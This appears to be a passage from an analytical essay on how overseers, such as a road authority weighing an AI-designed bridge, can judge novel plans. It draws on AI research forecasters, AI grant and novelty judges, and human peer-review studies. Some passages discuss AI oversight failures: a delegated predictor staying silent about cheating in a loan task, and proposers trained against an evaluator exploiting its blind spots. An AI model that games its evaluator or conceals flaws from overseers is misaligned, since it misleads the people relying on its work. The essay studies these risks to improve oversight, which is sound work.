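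Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method has this drawback. They argue that the right balance depends on how much good and how much harm an incomprehensible plan could do. In January 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited. By the same reasoning, a Go player can accept a move they don't understand, since the worst outcome is a lost game, but a road authority might refuse a bridge design it doesn't understand.

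Medicine is a harder case for this view. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still don't fully agree on how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. A strict rule would have kept ether out of operating theatres in 1846 and might still do so today. Supporters can reply that doctors now have records of millions of patients, and that an anaesthetist can see the effect within minutes and stop the drug. The bridge has no such record, and nobody can reverse a collapse. This reply is reasonable, but supporters who make it concede that a good record can replace understanding. It also doesn't cover the first patients, who had no record to rely on.

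### When people only think they understand

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one works. Afterwards, people gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. An engineer who says "I understand the wind argument" may be making the same mistake.

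AI systems could make the illusion worse because they write fluent explanations. Lin and colleagues argue that people then stop checking once an answer sounds right, before testing it against counterexamples. Training a system on approval also rewards explanations that sound convincing. The oral examination in a comprehension audit is a sensible defence because people must explain the work themselves and answer follow-up questions, but it can't detect a wrong explanation that everyone shares. TeGenero could explain what TGN1412 was meant to do to T cells, but the monkeys' cells lacked the receptor that made the drug dangerous to people.

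### Can people learn to understand?

If people can learn the missing ideas, refusing a plan for now need not mean losing it. Physicists took months to work out why the new detector design included a three-kilometre ring, but they succeeded. The chess experiment by Schut and colleagues is the most direct test of whether experts can learn an AI system's ideas deliberately. The four grandmasters, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, went through three phases:

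1. They chose moves in positions built around three or four of AlphaZero's concepts, with four positions for each concept.
2. They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words.
3. They chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The improvements given earlier rest on only 12 positions per test for three of the grandmasters and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth grandmaster gained only one. In one position, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king's defence. This later made it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces, which goes against what chess players learn. The grandmaster who was shown this concept solved none of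 four positions before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position about giving up material to gain space, but missed its move in a later position on the same theme. Some grandmasters mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. Practice or easier positions could explain part of the gain, since Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group and note that the positions may have varied in difficulty.

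Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero more than half the time. But the authority's engineers have an easier task than the grandmasters, who had to find the move themselves. The engineers only have to follow and test an argument that someone shows them. The authority could make the supplier responsible for teaching them, and delay its decision while they learn. If a year of lessons and delay cost £10 million, the bridge would still be £90 million cheaper than the alternative.

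At the end of the year, the engineers might still not understand the argument. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting the overseer delegate to a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. Only the predictor would then have to understand the plan. But the overseer would have to trust the predictor to report any problems with it. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden hints of nationality might correctly forecast a high score and never mention the cheating.

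## The view that AI evaluators should predict how plans will turn out

An overseer can rely on a forecaster without understanding the plan, but must know how often the forecaster is right. Supporters of this view would train an AI model on thousands of past plans with known outcomes, test it on plans left out of its training, and give its forecasts as much weight as the test justifies. The road authority could then use the model to estimate the chance that the new bridge will fail, and approve the design if the estimate, corrected for the model's past errors, is below 22%.

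A model can learn from far more plans than any engineer sees in a career. It also makes the outside view easier to apply. Kahneman and Tversky's *r* sets how far to move from the class average towards a judgment about the single case. Most human reviewers have to guess it, but anyone can measure it for a model by running the model on old plans. Supporters also hope that skill learned where people can check the answers will carry over to plans where they cannot, as it must if the model is to judge plans without precedent.

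### Training on past results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a forecaster in four steps:

1. They extracted pairs of AI research ideas from conference papers and recorded which idea had done better on most of the tests used to compare them. The descriptions left out all results.
2. They split the pairs by date. The 6,000 training pairs came from before June 2024, when the knowledge of their base model, GPT-4.1, ended. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one later idea.
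3. They trained the model to name the winner, using the two descriptions and older papers that a search tool had found.
4. They asked about each test pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

The split by date matters because a model may repeat a result from its training data instead of forecasting it. GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing before this training and was right 77% of the time afterwards. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the system chose correctly 29 times, and the majority vote of five specialists was correct 22 times.

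*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar 77.1% with a much smaller model. GPT-5, which is far larger but did not have the training, scored 61.1%. But the paper's main training and test sets cover the same years, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting the future.

### Comparisons with experts

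*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models and 171 experts on pairs of versions of recent abstracts, one real and one with a changed result. The models picked the real one far more often than the experts did, and checks found no sign that they had memorised the abstracts. But spotting a false result is easier than forecasting a true one. Wen and colleagues point out that even a small model can score above 80% on this kind of test after training.

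*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some required a number or an explanation instead of a choice between options.

| Task | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the real neuroscience result (Luo and colleagues) | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| Pick the better AI research idea, 45 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 64.4% | 48.9% |
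| Predict results in natural science (Sehwag and colleagues) | 14–26% | about 20% |

The experts in the natural-science test could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models scored around 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. An overseer could therefore act on the experts' confident answers and ignore the rest, but could not do the same with the models'. In neuroscience, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident.

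Newer models predict the results of machine-learning experiments fairly well. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five of them predict how much each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the real outcomes. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. The study did not compare the models' predictions with those of people.

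All five models underestimated large changes. When a change was worth 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. Some underestimation is reasonable, because a forecaster who is unsure should stay closer to the average, as Kahneman and Tversky advised. To estimate the outcome from a prediction, an overseer needs the slope in the other direction, which is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80. The overseer should therefore expect about 80% of the change Opus 5.5 predicts, so its forecasts were, if anything, slightly too far from the average.

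### Judging grants and ideas

Most grant applications have no measured result to learn from, so researchers compare AI scores with human opinion. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, compared the two for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

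The best model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the average reviewer score and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. Two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24, so the model was only slightly worse than a second reviewer at matching the first. These correlations are low mainly because reviewers disagree so much. If their errors are independent, even a model that perfectly captured their shared opinion would correlate at only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with any one of them.

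The model agreed much less with members of the final funding panels, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Part of that gap may be because panel members had read the reviews and the model had not. The study probably understates what AI can do, since confidentiality rules limited it to medium-sized models that saw only two sections of each application. But a higher correlation would still show only that a model agrees with reviewers, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

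A reward model is trained to score proposals, and developers can use the scores to select proposals or to train the system that writes them. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained one on 19,670 pairs of research ideas. In some pairs an accepted paper was matched with a rejected one, in others a much-cited paper was matched with a little-cited one, and the rest were synthetic. If two ideas have scores *a* and *b*, the model estimates that people would prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), which is 73% when the first scores one point higher.

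On later papers, IdeaReward picked the accepted idea 67.8% of the time and the more cited one 72.4%. The best scores among 23 other evaluators were 62.8% and 60.6%. This is a real improvement, but acceptance and citations also depend on how well the researchers carried out the idea. Being good at predicting one also may not make an evaluator good at predicting the other. SciJudge, an earlier evaluator, had the 60.6% score on citations but picked the accepted idea only 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

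AI judgments of novelty are even less reliable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges, with varying instructions, on conference papers that reviewers agreed were clearly original or clearly not, which should have made the task easy. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea in a pair novel and the other not could reverse more than half of its verdicts and change its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. Searching the literature and reasoning for longer helped little. These reversals are a problem even if the reviewers' labels are wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

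Narrower questions seem to help. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised published papers as new proposals. The existing checks that caught the most copies also rejected the most ideas that researchers later pursued. Their own check, which compares each claim in a proposal separately with earlier work, caught 97% of the copies and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of the later-pursued ideas. The road authority could use such a check to find out which parts of the bridge are new, but not whether they will work.

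Wording may also affect scores. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,245 journal articles and found that ChatGPT scored those with phrases such as "the first attempt" in their abstracts about 0.1 points higher on a four-point scale. The phrases may have raised the scores, but researchers also have more reason to use them when their work is original. The study could not fully separate the two explanations because it had only departmental averages for the human scores.

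Experiments that reword papers come closer to showing what causes higher scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which AI models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims bolder or more cautious. AI evaluators generally scored the bolder versions higher and the cautious versions lower, although the research was the same. Kousha and Thelwall also describe a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which people tended to fund the proposals they rated as novel, but ChatGPT-4o did not favor those proposals. An AI evaluator may therefore reward claims of novelty more than novelty itself.

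### Forecasts for unfamiliar plans

A predictor trained on past plans also judges a new plan by comparing it with a reference class, but its user can't see which plans are in that class. When an authority compares its planned bridge with other large bridges, everyone can see the comparison and dispute it. The predictor may also be least accurate on the plans that least resemble its training data.

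Some of the best evidence on this comes from a system that proposes scientific laws about AI. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) asked the system for either accurate or novel laws, with or without access to published papers. They then compared each law's predictions with papers from the following six months, and asked the model how likely each law was to be true.

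| Type of law requested | Later evidence that supported it | Model's own estimate | Laws with any later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with papers | 90% | 83% | 51% |
| Accurate, from memory | 88% | 79% | 45% |
| Novel, with papers | 61% | 76% | 16% |
| Novel, from memory | 34% | 67% | 4% |

The model's estimates fell much less than its accuracy did. They were slightly too low for the accurate laws and far too high for the novel ones, so an overseer who had checked the model only on familiar claims would have trusted it too much on novel ones. The experiment may exaggerate the drop, because the request for novelty also pushed the model towards more specific predictions, which are easier to get wrong, and because only 34 of the novel laws written from memory had any later evidence.

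Wen and colleagues found less sign of a problem. Their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won. On 33 unpublished pairs, each comparing a new idea with an established method, it was right 21 times, about the same rate as on the 45 published pairs. But random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 right 8% of the time. The system also leaned towards new concepts. It was right 82% of the time when the idea with the more novel conceptual framework won, and 61% of the time otherwise.

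Experience with one problem may help with similar ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that records of past experiments improved the choice of new ones, raising the best gain by 15.8% when the records came from the same research environment and by 11.6% when they came from others. All nine environments involved AI models, though, so they differ from each other much less than a suspension bridge differs from a web of crossing cables.

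A model can at least help identify plans for which its forecasts deserve less weight. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used language models to measure how improbable the text of more than two million new papers was. The most improbable papers were more likely than others to end up among the most celebrated work, and also among the most discounted. If a model rates a plan as improbable, an overseer therefore has reason to expect a wider range of outcomes and to keep the forecast closer to the base rate, but not to conclude that the plan is good or bad.

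### When there are no outcomes to check

How accurate the evaluator is on unfamiliar plans could decide whether the authority builds the bridge. Suppose the authority starts from the 40% failure rate for computer-optimised designs, and the evaluator says the bridge is sound. If its verdicts are right 77% of the time, for good and bad designs alike, the chance of failure falls to 17% and the authority should build. If they are right only 64% of the time, the chance is 27% and it should refuse. The dividing line is an accuracy of about 70%. (The two accuracies come from choices between research ideas and serve here only as an illustration.)

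Even if the evaluator's true accuracy were 77%, the authority would have to test it on about a hundred unfamiliar bridges with known outcomes to be reasonably confident that its accuracy was above 70%, and those bridges don't exist. A partial substitute is to train a model only on records from before some past innovation, such as the first cable-stayed bridges, and test how well it forecasts what followed. There are few such cases for bridges, but many more for drugs and software.

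Measures that stand in for outcomes can mislead. *HindSight* (2026) tested AI-generated ideas by checking whether similar work appeared in the next 30 months. Ideas that AI judges rated as more novel matched later papers less often. The judges may have been rewarding vague ambition, but the test also favours ideas that many people were already close to having, and it treats an idea that nobody tried the same as one that failed.

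A good record on one property is also little evidence about another. In one set of machine-learning competitions described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well it worked. A persuasive explanation can't replace a record either. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that AI models gave reasons much like those of human experts, but their novelty scores differed significantly from the experts'.

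### When the proposer and the evaluator share errors

If an AI system designed the bridge, an evaluator built on similar data might miss a flaw that the designer missed. This problem is separate from favouritism, for which recent evidence is weak. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which differences in quality explained why AI-assisted reviews seemed to prefer AI-assisted papers. Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, but comparing models cannot detect an error that all of them make.

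In the neuroscience test, Luo and colleagues found that models tended to find the same questions hard. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and people. A second AI evaluator may therefore add little. Suppose two evaluators are each right 77% of the time, and both approve the bridge. The first approval lowers the chance of failure from 40% to 17%. The second lowers it to 6% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 17% if they always make the same errors. A less accurate human reviewer may add more than a second model, because the human makes different errors.

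The danger grows if developers train the proposer to score well with the evaluator. Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to train AI systems that generate ideas this way. Such training would also reward any design whose flaws the evaluator misses, so the evaluator's record on ordinary designs would no longer show how often it is wrong about the proposer's designs. The authority could reduce this risk by keeping an evaluator that the designers have never had access to, and by testing it on the proposer's earlier designs that engineers have since built or tested to failure.

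## Do experts misjudge novel proposals?

How much an overseer should rely on AI evaluators depends partly on how well people judge novel plans. Most of the evidence comes from research funders and journals, which record how experts scored each proposal or manuscript.

Expert scores can go wrong in two ways. They can scatter, with reviewers giving the same proposal very different scores, or they can be biased, with reviewers as a group scoring one kind of proposal too high or too low. A score is *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the proposal's real merit, *b* is the bias for or against proposals of its kind, and *e* is an error that varies from reviewer to reviewer.

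A funder can reduce scatter by averaging the scores of more reviewers, but this leaves the bias in place and can make its effects worse. Suppose that a novel proposal and a conventional one have equal merit, that reviewers take one point off for novelty, and that *e* has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With one reviewer per proposal, the novel one gets the higher score 34% of the time. This falls to 20% with four reviewers per proposal and 6% with 14, because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes offset the penalty. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the problem is scatter or bias before hiring more reviewers.

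### How much reviewers disagree

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian research funders. They analysed the 89,284 reviews that had complete data and at least one comparable review of the same application. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and their scores differed from the application's mean by an average of 0.57 points.

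Most applications got similar scores, so even a difference that small could change their order. Inter-rater reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from the proposals and not from who scored them, is a better measure. Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 good. For a single review, reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. For the average of all the reviews an application received, typically three to five, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

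If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). To reach a reliability of 0.75, the funder with the lowest single-review reliability would need 14 reviewers per application, and the funder with the highest would need eight.

With a reliability of 0.50, luck plays a large part in which applications are funded. If two panels with this reliability scored the same applications independently and each funded the top fifth, they would agree on about 44% of the winners, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, compared with 20% if they chose at random.

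Reliability can be low even when reviewers don't disagree widely. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the least disagreement among its reviewers, but its reliability was also the lowest because its applications received such similar scores. A panel that reviews many equally good proposals will look unreliable even if its members are careful.

Little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being harsher than others. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how much they disagreed, while differences between applications accounted for 24.1%. Another 55.2% was unexplained, which includes individual reviewers' reactions to particular applications. When Hesselberg and colleagues corrected every score for the reviewer's usual harshness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

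Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but specialists disagreed roughly 15% more. Specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Reviewers who had to read in depth disagreed roughly 6% less. Funders would therefore gain little by replacing or retraining their reviewers. Clearer criteria and more reviewers per application should help more, though Hesselberg and colleagues expect only modest gains. They also warn against aiming for perfect agreement, since reviewers who are too alike may miss the same faults.

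An overseer can allow for scatter in reviewers' scores with the formula that Kahneman and Tversky used for forecasts. At the Research Council of Norway, the average score was about 5 and the reliability of one review was 0.23. If a single reviewer gives an application 3, the best guess at a very large panel's average score is 5 + 0.23 × (3 − 5), or about 4.5. If four reviewers average 3, the best guess is 3.9. Even a very large panel could be wrong, though, and the formula can't correct for that.

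### Whether scores predict results

The evidence conflicts on whether experts misjudge novel proposals. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that, among applicants with similar records, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. The panels had therefore learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

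Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds anything outside that range. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

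The two analyses are compatible. A 15% difference is useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it is much smaller than the variation between individual grants, so it barely helps anyone choose between two good applications. Fang and colleagues accept that panels can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, but neither analysis tests this properly because both cover only NIH-funded grants.

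Citations are also a slow measure of novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel research had a high potential for major impact but its impact was less certain. According to a Social Science Space summary of their research, moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become significantly more likely than others to be among the most cited. A funder that judges its reviewers by three years of citations may wrongly conclude that they were right to doubt a novel proposal.

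### An experiment with 150 proposals

The most direct test of bias took place at an American medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with the school's administrators to change the rules of a real competition for research on endocrine (hormone) disease. In the first round, applicants submitted hypotheses and approaches in single-author proposals of about six pages. The top 12 proposals would each win $2,500, and their ideas would shape a second round with $1 million in grants.

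The competition attracted 150 proposals, and 142 researchers at the school agreed to evaluate them. Roughly a third of the evaluators had published on the disease, a third had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 ratings. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

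A librarian then gave each proposal about 12 keywords from the standard index of medical research. The researchers used these keywords for two measurements:

- Distance compares a proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The less they overlap, the further the proposal is from the evaluator's expertise.
- Novelty is the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 of them are new, the share is one half.

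The researchers ranked the results of each measurement from 1% to 100%.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. This result is strong because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. After adjusting for differences between evaluators and between proposals, scores were about 0.9 points higher when the evaluator's field was furthest from the proposal than when it was closest. If the school had used only the closest expert's score for each proposal, the average proposal would have moved 32 places in the ranking, though some of that movement would come from relying on a single evaluator.

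Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher on proposals close to their own field because they see more faults. Rivalry could also explain it, but the pattern was much the same for junior and senior evaluators, and no stronger when the proposal was also novel. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In a study they cite of NIH committees, applicants who had cited committee members were more likely to win funding, although those committees knew who the applicants were.

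The evidence on novelty is weaker because the researchers couldn't randomly vary how novel a proposal was. They had to compare different proposals and adjust for topic, length and the authors' records, and they had the data to do this for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs. After these adjustments, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth. Among less novel proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher.

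Without the adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points and could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments reveal a real effect, because adding more of them generally made the estimate larger. But a result that appears only after adjustment depends on choosing the right adjustments. The 689 pairs also come from at most 72 proposals. Each proposal has a single novelty value, however many people score it, so the pairs provide less evidence about novelty than their number suggests.

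Even if evaluators mark down novel proposals, they may be right to. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misunderstand ideas outside their knowledge, but they say they cannot rule out that novel work has worse results on average. Their experiment did not track how the projects turned out.

### Risk and novelty at the NIH

Research grants at the NIH seem to show the opposite pattern for novelty. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 grant cycles, or periods of funding, between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can apply to renew a grant at the end of a cycle, and 45% of cycles led to a renewal. The study used the papers from each cycle to measure risk in four ways, then compared renewal rates for the riskiest and least risky tenths of cycles. The comparisons adjust for the scientist's record, age and institution, among other things.

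| Measure of risk | What makes a cycle risky | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Some of its papers are cited heavily and others hardly at all | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later work cites one of its papers and ignores what that paper built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The scientist combines topics that are new to them | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | The scientist combines topics that comparable grant holders do not | 4.0 points |

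Riskier work had a lower renewal rate on every measure of risk, while more novel work had a higher one, and the two differences were about the same size. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty hardly changed the gap in renewal rates between riskier and safer work.

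Funders may like novel ideas that are easy to test. Azoulay and Greenblatt's example is the theory that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which one researcher tested by swallowing the bacterium. *How should novelty be valued in science?* argues that funders and journals value novelty too highly, and notes that NIH applicants must list what makes their research new.

The NIH study covers only projects that had already won a grant, so it can't show how panels treated novel or risky proposals the first time. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal. The study's measures of risk come from the results of the first grant cycle, and some rely on citations that arrived years after the committee had decided. Azoulay and Greenblatt report an association and do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

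They offer two reasons to think the penalty is too large. First, a sensible funder should tolerate risk most where it knows least about what a project might be worth. Yet the penalties for pivoting and standing out were larger in more novel research, and most of the penalties were larger for scientists on their first major grant. Second, when risky work did win renewal, later patents tended to cite its papers more often than papers from safer work, which would make sense if the committees had set a higher bar for risky projects.

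The evidence from patents is weaker than it looks, because a fair committee could produce the same pattern. Suppose the true values of conventional projects are spread evenly between 8 and 12, those of risky projects between 0 and 14, and the committee renews every project worth at least 10. It will renew half of the conventional projects, with an average value of 11, and 29% of the risky ones, with an average value of 12. The risky projects are renewed less often and do better afterwards, even though the committee held both kinds to the same standard. A convincing test would compare risky and conventional projects that only just won renewal.

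### Finished work and proposals

Journals review research after it is complete, and they do not seem to penalise novelty. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used confidential records of reviews and decisions. The final version of the study covered 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals, according to *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022). More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

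Editors seem to be responsible for much of this preference. In the 2021 version, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers at the top journal neither favoured nor penalised novelty, while editors strongly favoured it. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can assess finished novel work without marking it down.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, was 18% lower than for comparable papers. This could be a sign of bias, but researchers may also avoid the leading journals or choose specialist ones for unusual papers. Submission records are better evidence about reviewers because they include rejected papers.

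Novelty seemed to hurt the proposals at the medical school but not the NIH renewals or the manuscripts, possibly because the renewals and manuscripts came with results. The medical school's evaluators had only a hypothesis and a plan. An NIH committee considering a renewal can see what the scientist achieved with the first grant, and a journal's reviewers can examine the data. Misha Teplitskiy suggests that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage early on, when their success is much less certain. If so, reviewers are cautious about novelty mainly when they have no evidence on whether the idea works.

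The explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways too. Many weak novel ideas probably never reach a renewal committee or a journal, so the ones that do may be unusually good. The medical school's keyword measure also counts only combinations that nobody had published before, while the NIH measure counts combinations up to three years old. The NIH measure may therefore also give high scores to scientists who join a fashionable field early.

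One way to test the explanation would be to have similar reviewers judge the same projects before and after the results are known. Some journals already review a study's plan before anyone analyses the data, as happened with the study by Hesselberg and colleagues. If reviewers rate novel studies poorly at that stage but well once they have results, the missing results probably explain the poor ratings.

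### The weight of a stated risk

Reviewers also react strongly when someone spells out a risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to score short summaries of invented proposals, as if they were listening to a colleague on a panel. Each reviewer scored one summary without weaknesses and a second with weaknesses in the scientist's experience, the research method or both. The second summaries all described the same significance and novel hypotheses.

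The weaker proposal got a worse overall score from 65% of reviewers when the problem was the scientist's experience, 79% when it was the method and 88% when it was both. That reaction is reasonable, since the proposals were worse. But when a summary mentioned a risk, the scores for significance and innovation influenced the overall score less. Reviewers also gave the research environment lower marks, though its description was just as favourable. Reviewers' openness to new experiences, which the researchers used as a rough measure of risk tolerance, did not predict their overall scores.

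Gallo and Schmaling suggest that the wording of the summaries mattered. The summaries described the risk in detail, explaining for example that a toxic side effect in the first stage would prevent the later stages, but described the benefit only as a high potential for use in patients. Reviewers might judge a proposal more fairly if it stated the benefits as precisely as the risks. However, the experiment did not vary novelty, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. Real reviewers can also read the full proposal.

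Scores also varied more for the riskier summaries. That variation can hurt a proposal, depending on how the funder combines scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funders usually rely on a simple average, which favours proposals that everyone rates highly. On a ten-point scale, a proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 3 averages 7.7 and loses to one with three scores of 8, even though two reviewers thought it was outstanding.

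Carson and colleagues argue that this hurts novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high scores. The evidence that reviewers disagree more about novel work is mixed. Neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found that they did, and the experiment with invented summaries suggests that risk divides reviewers more than novelty does. A funder that wants to protect unusual proposals should therefore check whether its own reviewers disagree about them before it changes its voting rules.

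### Start-ups and famous rejections

Investors in start-ups have a similar problem to the NIH panels studied by Fang and colleagues, which could hardly rank the top proposals. A 2014 study by William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, found that investors may be able to spot companies with little potential but have a very limited ability to tell which of the companies they fund will succeed spectacularly. This is a serious weakness because a few such companies earn most of the profits. But it doesn't show that investors are biased against novel companies, since they could be equally bad at ranking conventional ones.

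People who believe experts are biased often cite great discoveries that experts first dismissed, such as Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence for handwashing in nineteenth-century hospitals. These cases prove that experts can be badly wrong, but they are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a panel receives 1,000 novel proposals, 20 of which would lead to breakthroughs, and can fund 100.

| | Skilled panel | Panel that picks at random |
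|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs funded | 15 | 2 |
| Breakthroughs rejected | 5 | 18 |
| Other proposals funded | 85 | 98 |
| Other proposals rejected | 895 | 882 |

The skilled panel finds three-quarters of the breakthroughs but rejects the other five, and the scientists who proposed those five can tell a good story about how the reviewers were wrong. Few people hear about the 895 proposals the panel rightly rejected. Someone who knows only the stories cannot tell how good the panel was, because that also depends on the other three numbers.

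Boudreau and colleagues report that authors abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the research that would have followed, so nobody knows whether any of these would have led to a breakthrough. The famous cases of mistaken rejection therefore leave out both the mistakes that nobody discovered and the rejections that were right, and they can't show whether experts are too harsh or too lenient overall.

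### Separating bias from a justified discount

To find out whether reviewers are biased against novelty, a funder would need to know what happens to proposals that it would normally reject. It could fund a random selection of novel and conventional proposals with the same scores and compare the results. If the novel ones did better, the reviewers had been too harsh on them. If both did equally well, the lower scores that novel proposals tend to get would be justified. Lotteries among proposals near the funding line already provide some of this randomness.

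Such a test would be slow and expensive. If 10% of conventional proposals and 15% of novel ones succeeded, the funder would need nearly 700 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It might also have to wait nine years or more to learn how the novel projects turned out. The funder would have to define novelty in advance, because studies using different measures have reached different conclusions. It would also need to count rare large successes separately, because two groups with the same success rate can differ greatly in value.

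Without such data, the road authority has no good reason to add points to the new bridge design to make up for bias. The only experiment with randomly assigned reviewers could not show that low scores for novelty were mistaken, and the size of its estimate depended heavily on the adjustments. The authority can be more confident that specialists tend to score more harshly, so the same people should score both designs. If wind engineers scored the new design and general planners scored the suspension bridge, the new design might look worse simply because its reviewers were harsher.

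The authority should also ask reviewers to separate the faults they have found from their unease about an unfamiliar design. Other engineers can check a specific fault, such as a joint that will corrode, so the authority can use it whether or not the reviewer is biased. General unease is harder to use, because the authority's estimate may already account for the design's novelty. Suppose the authority starts from the 10% failure rate for first-of-a-kind structures, then raises its estimate to 25% because the engineers dislike building something so new. The new estimate is above the 22% at which the authority should refuse the bridge, but it counts the novelty twice, and nobody has found a specific fault.

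## Are AI-written proposals harder to judge than human ones?

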